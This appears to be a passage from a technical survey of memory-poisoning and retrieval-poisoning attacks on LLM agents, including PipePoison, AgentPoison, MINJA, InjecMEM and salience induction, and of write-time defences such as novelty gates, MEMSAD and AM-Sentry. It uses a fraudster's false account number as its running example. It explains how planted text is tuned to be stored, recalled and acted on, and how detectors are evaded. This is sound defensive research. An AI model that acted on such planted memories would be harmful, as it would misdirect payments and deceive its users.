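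This approach accounts for much of the attack's success. In a test with Mem0, where the local copy matched the victim's system, the attack succeeded in 43% of cases when the optimiser received only a pass or fail result for each whole attempt. Scoring the three stages separately raised this to 52%, and accounting for their order raised it to 73%. Across all 12 combinations of agent software and memory system, PipePoison averaged 73.4%, compared with 54.3% for the best earlier attack.

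The attack also worked on systems that the attacker had not copied:

| Parts of the victim's system missing from the attacker's copies | Whole attack succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 71–74 |
| Language model and embedding model | 73–74 |
| Agent software and memory system | 63–64 |
| All four | 58–64 |

Changing the model alone made no visible difference to the attack's success rate, while changing the software lowered it by several points. Too much tuning reduced transfer to other systems because the text became too specialised. With a stricter stopping rule, success rose to 91% on a system that matched the attacker's copy but fell from 67–69% to 46–58% on three other systems.

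The attack also succeeds less often when the tool returns other material alongside the planted text. It succeeded in 71–76% of cases when the planted text was the only item returned, but in only 47–52% when the tool returned ten items, largely because the memory writer preserved the false claim less often. An agent that reads a lot before it writes to memory may therefore be harder to poison through any single page.

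Yang and colleagues found that the stage of an attack that most needs improvement depends on the memory system. With their optimiser, Mem0 stored the attack text in 77.4% of runs, up from 60.8%. Letta already stored nearly everything, so the gain there came from the agent acting on the text more often. It carried out the attack in 64% of the later tasks in which it recalled the text, up from 24%.

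They also reused the text, which they had optimised for GPT-5.6 Luna, with three other language models, and Mem0 stored it in 71–94% of runs. Getting the agent to act on the text carried over less well. The agent carried out the attack in only 2% of later tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 16% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 21% with Luna.

Nobody has tested this, but an attacker could presumably add a novelty gate to the local copies and tune the text to pass it. The text might then be harder to transfer to the victim's agent, because the attacker's invented memory store could differ from the victim's in the entries that affect the gate's decision.

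### What the attacker has to know and control

*MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the formation of memories, separates attackers who influence what a system learns from those who control the stored content directly. The second group needs much more access. AgentPoison originally belonged to it, while MINJA, MemPoison and PipePoison all leave the writing to the victim's own system. They still need quite different things:

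| Attack | How the text reaches the agent | What the attacker must run or see | What must happen later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | An ordinary user's questions, in a shared memory | The agent's answers | Someone asks about the chosen patient, product or term |
| MemPoison | A conversation in a shared memory, or an outside document | A local embedding model | The trigger appears |
| PipePoison | An outside source, such as a web page | Complete local agents with memory | Someone asks about the expected subject |

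MemPoison's need for a local embedding model does little to limit the attack. Using eight embedding models, Hongtao Wang and colleagues tuned triggers on one model and tested them on others. Many combinations worked well. The attack tended to work best on models that give even unrelated texts a high similarity. Wang and colleagues did not test retrieval that combines embeddings with keyword search, where they expect transfer may be weaker.

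Shared memory is a stronger assumption. It is realistic for a workplace assistant that serves a whole team, where one dishonest member or one stolen account would be enough for an attack. If nobody else can write to the memory of the bookkeeper's agent, the fraudster would need to use an email or document. The MemPoison paper describes this route, but its main experiments did not use it. PipePoison's results are better evidence for it.

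The trigger may be the biggest limitation. An attacker can hide it in a document that the victim later asks the agent to summarise, or choose a phrase that the victim is likely to use. But the fraudster would have to get a second text in front of the agent at about the time of the payment, which a planted memory normally makes unnecessary. The experiments added the trigger to every test question, so the success rates don't account for sessions where it never appears. If it appeared in one in ten relevant sessions, a 95% success rate would fall to 9.5%.

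An attacker can do without a special trigger by using words that are common in the subject itself. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a record with a single message that contained typical terms from a field such as health, so that ordinary questions about health could recall it. This made recall less reliable, and in MemoryOS, their main test system, at most 35.4% of later questions on the subject retrieved the record. They assumed full access to the agent's language model while tuning the attack, which an outsider would have only if the agent ran on a model with public weights.

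## How planted memories are recalled and believed

A planted memory has no effect until the agent recalls it, so an attacker has to write text that will pass the novelty gate and then be recalled for a later request the attacker has never seen. Text unlike everything else in the store is more likely to pass the gate, but that difference can also prevent the agent from recalling it.

### Ranking by similarity

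A basic retriever returns the $k$ stored entries with the highest cosine similarity to the request's embedding $q$:

$$R(q, M) = \underset{m \in M}{\text{top-}k}\; \cos(q, m)$$

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm is about to hire a courier. The fraudster learns of this and emails a false account number for the courier, which the agent saves. A month later, the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the courier's first invoice, and the retriever returns the two closest entries.

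| Rank | Entry | Similarity to the request | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The courier's account number (false) | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | The paper supplier's account number | 0.65 | Yes |
| 3 | Invoices go out on Fridays | 0.50 | No |
| 4 | The office's opening hours | 0.15 | No |
| 5 | The bookkeeper's preferred train seat | 0.05 | No |

The false entry comes first by a wide margin because nothing else in the store is about the courier.

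### When a text is both new and easy to recall

The next table compares this email with two other false texts the fraudster might send. It assumes SAGE with a threshold of 0.10 and a large kappa, so that novelty depends almost entirely on the closest stored entry.

| False text | Closest similarity in the store on arrival | SAGE's decision | Similarity to the later payment request |
|---|---|---|---|
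| A changed account number for the paper supplier | 0.95 | Drops it | 0.80 |
| A strange story about a pigeon | 0.10 | Stores it | 0.05 |
| An account number for the new courier | 0.70 | Stores it | 0.90 |

The pigeon story is the most novel of the three, but the agent will probably never recall it when paying a bill. The changed account number would be easy to recall, but SAGE did not store it. Only the courier's account number both passes the gate and is close to a later request.

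This works because the store doesn't cover the courier yet, so the request is far from everything in it. The request's closest similarity to a sound entry is 0.65, so even a planted text with the same embedding as the request would have a novelty of (1 − 0.65)/2 = 0.175, and SAGE would store it directly. The attacker therefore doesn't have to trade novelty against recall on a subject the user has not yet raised. On a familiar subject, such as the paper supplier, the attacker has less room to make a text both novel and likely to be recalled.

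An entry can also reach the agent without matching the request. Yang and colleagues describe a run in which the closest results in the memory system Memora did not include the planted text. One of those results was a harmless fact with a link to the session it came from. Memora followed the link and returned that session, including the planted text.

A retriever that always returns five entries will also return a poor match if the store holds only five.

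### PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a few planted texts can control the answers of a system that looks up passages in a document collection before it responds. The attack added five false texts for each targeted question to a collection of 2.68 million sound ones. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of these questions on one dataset.

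Each text had to be similar enough to the question for the retriever to return it, and it had to lead the model to the false answer. These aims can conflict, since a copy of the question would match almost perfectly but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore split each text into two parts, one for each aim.

The PoisonedRAG attacker knew the target questions in advance and could add texts to the collection, for example by editing Wikipedia. The attacker could not read the collection or query the language model, and in the 97% test did not know the retriever. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which proposes a rival attack, PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. This takes several planted texts on a familiar subject, and a novelty gate would probably drop some of them as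 near-copies. One planted text may be enough on a new subject, because there are no correct texts to outnumber.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes much more access. The attacker writes entries directly into the agent's memory, knows the embedding model, and gets a trigger phrase into the user's later request. The attacker chooses a trigger that moves the embedding of any request containing it far from those of ordinary requests, and puts the same trigger in the planted entries. The embeddings of these entries are then unlike the rest of the store but very close to that of the altered request.

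Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent. On average, the agent retrieved only planted examples in 81.2% of tests. Distance from ordinary requests contributed a lot to this. When the researchers stopped aiming for that distance in one set of tests, the retrieval rate fell from 80.0% to 57.4% for the driving agent, from 65.5% to 25.5% for the question-answering agent and from 98.9% to 65.6% for the health-records agent.

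This is good evidence that a planted entry can be both distant from ordinary text and easy to recall. But the attack requires changing the user's request, which someone who can only send the agent an email usually can't do. The entries also went straight into memory, bypassing any write policy that could have rejected them.

The average rate of harmful outcomes, 62.6%, is harder to interpret. In one experiment with Llama 3, the health-records agent took the planted action only 7.7% of the time after recalling the entries, yet the harmful outcome occurred in 68.9% of tests. Chen and colleagues don't report how often that outcome occurs without an attack.

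The researchers also added 700 records to the health-records agent's memory to make the agent harder to attack. The memory originally held four records, and almost every method they compared succeeded against the agent.

### InjecMEM and typical text

The InjecMEM attack of August 2026 uses terms typical of a subject, such as health, instead of a trigger, which places its planted message near the centre of that subject. Tian and colleagues compared this message with an ordinary paragraph about the same subject in MemoryOS, a system that retrieves by both keywords and embeddings. The table shows the average percentage of later questions on the subject for which MemoryOS recalled the planted message.

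| Planted message | First question | First 10 questions | First 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraph | 58.1 | 25.2 | 8.8 |
| InjecMEM | 61.4 | 42.6 | 35.4 |

The two messages start out almost equal, but the one that covers the subject broadly lasts much longer. Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of entries on the subject, but they added only conversations about other subjects between test questions. Someone who often talks about their health would probably push the planted message out of the results sooner.

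InjecMEM's overall success rate of 35.6% matches the average of its three retrieval rates, 46.5%, multiplied by the 76.6% success rate after recall. The same calculation for the whole run of 50 questions gives only about 27%, so the overall figure overstates success across the full run. With MemGPT, another memory system, overall success was 18.1%.

The agent still recalled the planted message when Tian and colleagues filled its memory with real users' conversations instead of synthetic ones. The first question triggered recall 64.7% of the time for health and 60.0% for finance. The part of the message that controls the answer was less reliable. When they tuned it on one size of the Qwen2.5 model, it failed every time on a smaller and a larger version. Tuning it on two sizes at once raised success on those versions to 36.8% and 64.2%. Because the planted answer was a fixed insult, these results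 show control over the agent's output, but not that the agent believed a false claim.

A novelty gate would probably treat InjecMEM and AgentPoison differently. An AgentPoison entry is far from ordinary text, so it should score as new. An InjecMEM message resembles the usual conversation on its subject, so the gate might drop it if the user has already discussed that subject at length. If the user has never raised the subject, the message would be new to the store and likely to be retrieved when the user first asks about it.

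### False records of past success

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records in the memory of Data Interpreter, an agent that analyses data by writing and running code. The agent uses records of finished tasks as examples, and each false record described an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping a validation step, as a method that had worked. Like MINJA's records, these need no trigger.

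The store held 100 harmless records and 10 false ones. For each of 12 test requests, the agent retrieved the three closest records by keyword and the three closest by embedding, and merged the two lists. Of the 48 records it retrieved in total, 23 (48%) were false, although false records made up only 9% of the store. Srivastava and He suggest that combining two search methods helped the false records get retrieved, since a record needs to rank highly in only one of them, but they don't report results for each method alone.

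The test has serious limits. Srivastava and He wrote the 12 requests themselves, and several concern the same kinds of task as the false records. The attack also works only if the agent runs code it finds in a document, because that code builds the poisoned store. An attacker who can get an agent to run code could often do more direct damage. Srivastava and He state that the agent adopts the shortcuts, but they measured only how often it retrieved them.

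Other experiments did measure imitation. Agents repeated the faulty reasoning in MINJA's records, but in MPBench they acted on only a minority of the false precedents they had stored.

Contradictory records may further weaken a planted memory's influence. In an experiment in *The Envelope Layer* (2026), a model with two conflicting past experiences stopped using either, rather than looking for a compromise. If the same holds for facts, an agent that recalls both a genuine and a false account number might rely on neither and ask the bookkeeper. This would not help with the new courier, because the agent has only the false number and so sees no conflict.

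### Salience without false claims

After an agent recalls an entry, it may still rely on other content in its context window instead. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* that the way true facts are presented can determine which of them an agent uses. They tested agents on questions that must be answered in several steps, where each search depends on what the previous one found.

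One question is which drug reverses the active ingredient of the blood thinner Pradaxa, and the correct answer is idarucizumab. The edited document has a new, true sentence that links Pradaxa with warfarin, another blood thinner. The fact that vitamin K reverses warfarin is in bold at the top, and idarucizumab has been moved to a list of additional facts further down. The agent answers "vitamin K", though the document contains no false statements or instructions.

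Zhou and colleagues describe the agent's choice with a simple score for each candidate $e$:

$$B(e) = \alpha R(e) + \beta S(e)$$

Here $R$ is the candidate's relevance (how well it fits the question), $S$ is its salience (how prominent the text makes it), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights. They don't claim that models compute this sum. Suppose a document gives two true account numbers, one for the courier and one for a company that the fraudster owns, and both weights are 1. The courier's account has a relevance of 0.9 and a salience of 0.5, for a total of 1.4. The company's account has a relevance of 0.7 and the same salience, for a total of 1.2. If a new layout raises the salience of the company's account to 0.8, its total becomes 1.5 and the agent picks it.

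The attack changes four kinds of cue:

- *Position.* The attacker moves the facts about the wrong candidate to the start of the document and buries those about the right one.
- *Tone.* Words that express certainty go next to the wrong candidate, and words that express doubt go next to the right one.
- *Structure.* Headings, bold type and lists draw attention to the wrong candidate.
- *Closeness to the question.* An added true sentence connects the wrong candidate with the subject of the question.

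GPT-5.1 answered all 144 questions about finance and medicine correctly from the original documents. With the edited documents, it searched for the wrong thing in 83.3% of cases and gave a wrong final answer in 63.2%. In 52.1% of cases, it followed the specific wrong candidate the attacker had chosen. The edits changed only 8.4% of a document on average. When Zhou and colleagues reused the edited documents on other models and types of agent, 48.2% to 68.3% of the attacks still worked.

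Adding a sentence that connects the wrong candidate to the question mattered most. Attack success fell by 25.0 percentage points without it, by 15.2 without added emphasis, and by 12.5 without moving text to the top. Tone seems to matter least, because leaving it out of the defence described below raised attack success by only 2.8 points.

Questions that take several steps to answer are especially vulnerable, since one wrong choice misdirects the next search. If each of three steps had an independent 30% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 66% (1 − 0.7³).

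The 83.3% success rate comes from conditions that favoured the attacker. Every question had at least two plausible wrong candidates in its documents, and the attacker could watch the agent's searches and revise the text up to six times. The main test also guaranteed that the agent would find the edited document. With a real search system that returned three documents, the success rate was 75.0%.

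Zhou and colleagues tested retrieved documents, not agent memory. A memory writer that extracts separate facts would remove most cues from position and layout, but a sentence that links two subjects could be saved as a separate fact. If the store doesn't already contain that link, the fact should pass a novelty gate. Systems that save whole passages would keep more cues.

### What normalising the text costs

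Zhou and colleagues' defence, Salience Normalization, strips these cues from each document before the agent reads it. It shuffles the sentences and removes the formatting. It then deletes any of 40 listed words that express certainty or doubt, and weakens strong descriptions of roles, so that "the primary subsidiary" becomes "a subsidiary". The table compares this defence with others, in percentages.

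| Defence | Attack success | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 100 |
| Detector for prompt injection | 82.6 | 100 |
| Check that claims have support | 83.0 | 100 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 50.7 | 88.9 |
| Summary by a language model | 39.6 | 77.8 |
| Normalisation | 15.3 | 94.4 |
| Normalisation, when the attacker knows how it works | 23.6 | 94.4 |

Checks for instructions and false claims hardly help, since the documents contain neither. Normalisation works much better and takes less than 50 milliseconds per document, but it makes the agent answer 5.6% of ordinary questions wrongly. Its word lists are specific to finance and medicine, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that an expert would need two to four hours to adapt them to another field. Attackers can also use phrases that the lists don't include.

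The defence would need changes before anyone used it on agent memory. Random order could ruin a set of instructions or an account of who said what first. Deleting words of doubt is worse, because it would turn "the supplier has reportedly changed banks" into a statement of fact, an error that memory writers already introduce without the defence.

### Whether agents trust a memory more than a web page

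One reason an agent might believe a stored claim more readily than the page it came from is that the record of the claim's source is lost. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents keep track of evidence, describes this loss of provenance as a lasting effect of storing outside text. In the attack that *Utility Under Attack* (2026) studies, the system ranks planted entries only by similarity, unless it also takes their source into account.

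Where the agent sees the text may matter too. In MemoryDojo, the system puts recalled memories directly before the user's request, while a web page or an email arrives as the result of a tool call. Developers can warn a model to distrust tool results, but that warning wouldn't necessarily cover the agent's own memories.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that systems which infer trust from an entry's content give a high trust score to a planted claim that sounds confident.

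The evidence that agents trust memories more is mixed. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) compares planted memories with prompt injections in agents for blockchain services. Planted memories had a higher success rate with every model, often by a large margin, although more capable models resisted both attacks better. The paper attributes the difference to planted memories exploiting the agent's trust in its past context and not depending on suspicious phrasing. The two attacks may therefore have differed in wording as well as in where the text appeared, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from trust.

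In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues recorded how often an agent carried out an attack in the session where it first read the text and in later tasks where it recalled the text. The tuned text is the version they had optimised for its later effects on GPT-5.6 Luna. All figures are percentages.

| Memory system | Plain text, Luna: on reading | On recall | Tuned text, Luna: on reading | On recall | Tuned text, GPT-5.4-mini: on reading | On recall |
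|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3 | 23.4 | 19.4 | 47.1 | 51.6 | 25.9 |
| Graphiti | 23.1 | 23.2 | 4.3 | 30.4 | 50.5 | 0.7 |
| Letta | 24.2 | 23.6 | 25.8 | 64.1 | 48.4 | 6.0 |
| Mem0 | 21.0 | 13.9 | 9.7 | 29.3 | 64.5 | 3.8 |
| Memora | 23.1 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 32.1 | 72.0 | 49.8 |

With plain text, Luna was about as likely to act on a memory as on a tool result in four of the five systems, and less likely in Mem0. This is evidence against a general tendency to trust memories more than tool results. With tuned text, Luna acted on memories more often than on tool results in every system, but the tuning had selected texts for that effect. GPT-5.4-mini acted on the same tuned texts far more often when it first read them than when it recalled them from memory.

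These comparisons aren't controlled. The later tasks differed from the first one, the memory system may have reworded the text, and an agent may have recalled several copies of it at once. When the later task came from a different area of work, such as travel instead of banking, agents recalled the planted text less often and were much less likely to act on it when they did recall it.

In a controlled test, researchers could give the same agent the same request and sentence in every run, placing the sentence in a tool result in half of the runs and among the recalled memories in the other half. Repeating both versions with the source attached to the sentence would separate the effect of the sentence's place in the prompt from the effect of losing its source.

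## Checking content before it is stored

Before storing a claim, a memory system can check where it came from, what it says, whether it agrees with stored entries, and how unusual it is compared with them. In the case of the false account number for the new courier, only the source is suspicious, because the message came from an address the firm has never dealt with. The text is a polite, ordinary sentence, nothing in the store could contradict it, and the claim is no more unusual than any other fact about a new business partner.

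### Source, reputation and novelty

Zahn and Chana compared novelty with information about the source. Their gate scores each candidate on its source's reputation, a label for the source type (such as peer-reviewed or unverified) and novelty, which it measures as A-MAC does. It then takes a weighted sum of the three scores, with the largest weight on reputation. Candidates that score too low go to an archive outside the active store, and the system can restore them later.

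Zahn and Chana then switched signals off in their test with 10 true facts and 40 false distractors. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Signals in use | Correct answers (%) | Entries stored |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 100 | 12.8 |
| Source label only | 100 | 10.0 |
| Reputation and label | 98 | 11.4 |
| Reputation and novelty | 98 | 16.4 |
| Reputation only | 94 | 12.6 |
| Novelty only | 58 | 15.8 |

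The label scored perfectly because of the test's design. True facts came from verified sources and false ones from unverified sources, so the label practically gave the answer. Reputation also matched the truth by design, though less exactly.

Novelty alone did poorly, but better than random selection. A gate that kept 16 of the 50 candidates at random would keep only about a third of the true facts. Many distractors probably resembled one another, so the novelty gate dropped some of them as near-copies. The result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

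Real sources are sometimes wrong, so Zahn and Chana also put false facts into some of the verified sources. Accuracy with the gate fell from 98% to 78% when 5% of verified sources were wrong, to 74% at 10%, to 52% at 20% and to 30% at 30%. Without a gate it never exceeded 6%. Accuracy with the gate fell by much more than the share of wrong sources. With ten true facts per run, a 5% error rate should make one fact false in every two runs, yet the model got two more questions wrong in each run. Zahn and Chana don't explain this. Each figure seems to rest on only 50 questions, so some of the extra loss may be chance.

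They also tested the gate on 73 true facts from Wikipedia about 20 countries, scientists, companies, cities and historical figures, mixed with 292 false statements. With all three signals, the gate let in all the true facts and 37 false statements, and the model answered 97.8% of the questions correctly. Without the source label, the gate let in 72 true facts and 83 false statements, and accuracy was 96.4%. With no gate, accuracy was 85.2%.

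Zahn and Chana conclude that the method doesn't depend on accurate labels. But this version still used reputation, and they did not test novelty alone on Wikipedia. The model could also answer many of the questions without the store, which must be why it did so well when the store held more false statements than true ones.

A supplier's account number is different, because no model could know it from training. The closest test to this case used invented figures for how strongly drugs bind to molecules. With eight false entries for each true one, accuracy was 96.6% with the gate and 32.0% without it. Having a model judge each passage at recall instead gave 80.2% accuracy and took nine model calls per question, compared with one for the gate.

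Source checks also fail when a trusted component passes on false information. Some systems attach a cryptographic signature to each entry to show which component wrote it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a hijacked plugin with write permission can sign false entries, and reports that such entries passed both a signature check and a check for unusual entries. In the supplier story, the agent's own memory writer would sign the summary of the fraudster's email, so the false account number would be stored with a valid signature.

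### One statistic, two opposite rules

A novelty gate and an anomaly filter can start from the same number, the distance from a candidate $c$ to its closest stored entry:

$$D(c) = 1 - \max_i \cos(c, m_i)$$

The gate stores the candidate if $D$ is high enough, say at least 0.2, and the filter stores it if $D$ is low enough, say at most 0.6. The table shows both rules applied to the three false texts from the discussion of recall.

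| False text | $D$ | Novelty gate | Anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed account number for the paper supplier | 0.05 | Drops it | Stores it |
| An account number for the new courier | 0.30 | Stores it | Stores it |
| A strange story about a pigeon | 0.90 | Stores it | Rejects it |

A system that ran both rules would keep only the courier's account number, the most dangerous of the three. Moving the thresholds can't separate it from the genuine number, which would score about the same, because distance doesn't measure whether an entry is true or what its author intended. Each rule still has a sensible purpose, since repeated facts add clutter and some attacks place their entries far from ordinary text.

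In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) tested two standard outlier measures on planted memories. One measures an entry's distance to the ten nearest harmless entries. The other, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an entry is from the average, allowing for how much entries normally vary in each direction. An AUROC of 0.5 means a measure does no better than guessing.

| Measure | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM |
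|---|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest entries | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Apart from MINJA, the results are close to chance. At its working threshold, the Mahalanobis test also rejected 96.4% of harmless entries. Gowda attributes this to ordinary memories being so varied that many are outliers too. This counts against filters that reject unusual entries, and it does not support gates that prefer them.

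*MemPoison*, the benchmark by Jifeng Gao and colleagues, includes a filter based on surprise, which rejects text that a language model rates as improbable. The standard version did no better, reducing correct answers on ordinary tasks from 94.4% to 61.3%. Planted memories still changed the answer in 58.6% of cases, only slightly fewer than without a defence. A version adapted to the benchmark kept correct answers at 93.2% and lowered attack success to 30.5%.

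### Closeness to past requests

Gowda's own detector, MEMSAD, looks for entries that are unusually close to what the user asks. A planted entry has to resemble a later request if the agent is to recall it, so closeness may give it away. For a history $H$ of past requests, the score is

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{q \in H}\cos(c,q) + \frac{1}{2|H|}\sum_{q \in H}\cos(c,q)$$

The first part catches entries aimed at one request, and the second catches entries aimed at many. MEMSAD rejects a candidate entry if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average for known harmless entries.

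Suppose harmless entries score 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the limit is 0.40. A changed account number for the paper supplier has a similarity of 0.80 to an old payment request and 0.25 to requests on average. It scores 0.525, so MEMSAD rejects it. The courier's false number has a similarity of 0.50 to the closest request and 0.20 to requests on average, because nobody has asked about the courier yet. It scores 0.35, so MEMSAD accepts it.

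Gowda proves that, if the score uses only the closest request, small continuous changes to an embedding can't evade detection without also making the entry harder to recall. Detection and recall then depend on the same similarity. But the proof assumes that the history already contains the request the attacker is targeting. This assumption fails for new subjects, where a novelty gate is also easiest to pass.

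The main test used a store of 1,000 harmless entries, with 5 planted entries for AgentPoison, 10 for MINJA and 15 for InjecMEM. The table gives the percentage of planted entries that each check caught.

| Check | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMSAD | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| MEMSAD, with the trigger in the request history | 100 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Similarity to 16 fixed questions | 100 | 7 | 60 |
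| Watermark | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reject if MEMSAD, the fixed questions or the watermark objects | 100 | 100 | 100 |

MEMSAD catches every AgentPoison entry only when its history includes requests with the attacker's trigger, which a defender wouldn't normally have in advance. The system adds the watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to the wording of legitimate entries and rejects entries that lack it. Gowda notes that this fails when the agent saves text automatically and bypasses the check. Gowda credits MEMSAD with the combined system's perfect result on MINJA, but MEMSAD caught 40% and the fixed questions 7%, so the watermark must have caught at least 53%.

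An attacker can also replace words with synonyms. With about four or five replacements per entry, 80% to 100% of planted entries evaded MEMSAD and were just as easy to recall. The proof doesn't cover this because replacing a word is a discrete change rather than a small continuous one. But another table in the paper conflicts with this result, showing that MEMSAD still caught all AgentPoison entries and 80% of MINJA entries after synonym replacement. Gowda estimates that the replacements change the score by no more than about 0.02, which should help only entries that were already close to the limit.

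MEMSAD also needs representative requests to set its limit. With random requests, it wrongly rejected more than 95% of harmless entries.

### Judging the text itself

Content checks work best against text that looks like an attack. In one of Gowda's tests, GPT-4o-mini identified every planted entry and wrongly rejected none of the harmless ones, but the planted entries contained obvious commands. *When Agents Remember Too Much* reports a test using emails from its GhostWriter attack on office assistants. A ChatGPT-based detector for prompt injection caught 85% of the emails that contained orders, but only 6% of those that contained false facts or polite requests. A model trained to filter out injections caught none of the emails. *Utility Under Attack* also reports that content screening did not flag plainly worded false statements.

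Some systems judge an entry's content and give it a trust score. Sunil and colleagues built such a score for their health-records agent from a language model's assessment and checks for unsafe code, wrong answers and suspicious phrases. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries that reached it, including harmless ones, so the agent stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each of them the maximum score of 1.0, although 54 of the 82 were poisoned. The poisoned entries scored well because the score measured how convincing an entry was to the model, and the attackers had supplied convincing reasons.

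In the tests without trust scores, a few sound entries about the same patient protected the agent well. The agent doesn't have that protection when the store holds nothing about a patient or courier.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* proposes a simple way to stop convincing text from earning trust that its source doesn't deserve:

$$\text{trust} = \min(\text{trust in the source},\ \text{trust in the content})$$

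If the fraudster's address gets 0.2 and the well-written email gets 0.9, the claim gets the lower score, 0.2, rather than the average, 0.55. The claim keeps this score as it passes through trusted components, so the agent's own summary of the email doesn't count as a new and better source.

A theoretical argument supports recording the source at this stage too. *SMSR* (2026) argues that no fixed filter that judges memories at recall by content alone can be guaranteed to stop an attacker with unlimited resources, because some fluent text will pass the filter and still match the request. This argument is about the worst case, so a content filter may still stop many real attacks.

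### Agreement with other entries, and what it misses

Gao and colleagues' benchmark compares several of these checks on the same attacks. Some attacks plant a single harmful record. Others split a false claim into several records that each look harmless, such as one that mentions a second server, one that praises its speed and one that gives its address. A third group plants a record that has no effect until a particular subject comes up. The table shows how often, in percent, planted memories changed the agent's answer. The last column shows how often the agent answered correctly when there was no attack.

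| Defence | All attacks | Single record | Split claim | Waits for a subject | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
| Filter against unusual entries | 43.4 | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 | 94.0 |
| Consistency check | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
| Language model as judge | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 93.8 |
| Combination | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |

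The consistency check stopped nearly all the attacks that used a single record, but far fewer of the others. A check that examines one record at a time can't detect harm that arises only when several records are combined. The filter against unusual entries did surprisingly well on split claims, perhaps because rejecting one piece is enough to break the attack. It may be worth combining with other defenses, even though it hardly helps against single-record attacks. The combination in the last row also adjusts the ranking of memories at recall, so its result isn't due to write-time checks alone.

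Gao and colleagues also traced where attacks failed when write-time defences were on. The defences blocked 40.2% of single-record attacks before storage. Attacks that split a claim into pieces failed mainly at recall, with the pieces stored but not all recalled together in 38.6% of cases. When the pieces were recalled together, they changed the answer 83.6% of the time. Records designed to take effect only when a particular subject came up got through all the stages and changed the answer in 47.2% of cases.

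The runs without an attack left out the planted update instead of replacing it with a true one, so the small drop in correct answers doesn't measure how often a check would reject true updates. A consistency check could easily reject them, since a real change of bank account contradicts the old entry just as a false one does. If the false number is already in the store, the check could even block the correction.

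### AM-Sentry's storage rules

AM-Sentry, the defence in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, combines the source with the kind of claim. It has three storage policies. In the mildest, a language model simply decides whether a memory would be useful. In the middle one, the model rates usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, the type of claim $t$ and the origin $o$, each from 0 to 1, and two formulas combine the ratings:

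$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad V = t\,(1 - o)$$

The system stores a memory if its usefulness score $U$ is above 0.4 and its vulnerability score $V$ is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, a workflow 0.7, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0. A client has an origin score of 0.5 and an untrusted sender 0.2.

| Candidate | Vulnerability score | Below 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction from an untrusted sender | 0.80 | No |
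| Workflow from an untrusted sender | 0.56 | Yes |
| Instruction from a client | 0.50 | Yes |
| Contact detail from an untrusted sender | 0.08 | Yes |

The false account number would count as a contact detail or a fact, so it would pass easily. If the model rates it as essential but completely unreliable, its usefulness score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the system stores it. A false fact about where to send money can do as much damage as an instruction, but the formula treats facts as harmless.

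Under the strictest policy, the model scores each memory on seven points, including its potential for harm, its source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. A poor score for potential harm is enough to reject the memory. Otherwise, the system combines the other six scores, and a second model checks for signs that the text manipulated the first. The courier's false number would probably be rejected if the first model recognised that it could redirect payments. If the model missed this, the number might be stored, because it could score well for contradicting nothing, giving no instruction and having a clear future use.

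The researchers tested the policies on GhostWriter's polite emails, which agents without a defence nearly always stored. A-MAC still let in 84% of them on average. The middle policy let in 70% to 84% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest policy let in 15% on average across GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It let in 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the long checklist.

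The defence seems to make the agents' answers only slightly worse. The researchers asked the agents about a simulated working week in which deadlines and other details changed, so the test included true updates. On most models, the stricter settings lowered A-Mem's scores for word overlap with the correct answers by 0.01 to 0.04. But the attackers didn't know about the defence and didn't try to adapt to it. The researchers also chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

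### A policy in five steps

These results suggest using novelty for a smaller job than the one it has in SAGE. A policy for an agent that reads outside text could work as follows:

1. The system scores novelty only to decide which candidates to examine first. A high score doesn't admit a claim, and a low score doesn't delete one.
2. It decides admission by the source and the kind of claim. Outsiders can add routine facts, such as opening hours, but not standing instructions. If the source is missing, the system treats the claim as untrusted.
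3. It puts surprising claims from untrusted sources in quarantine, a separate area that ordinary searches don't cover. A claim counts as surprising here if it contradicts a stored entry, or if it matters a great deal and the store has nothing to check it against.
4. It releases a claim from quarantine only after independent confirmation.
5. It asks the user before storing anything consequential, such as payment details, passwords or permissions, even if the source is normally trustworthy.

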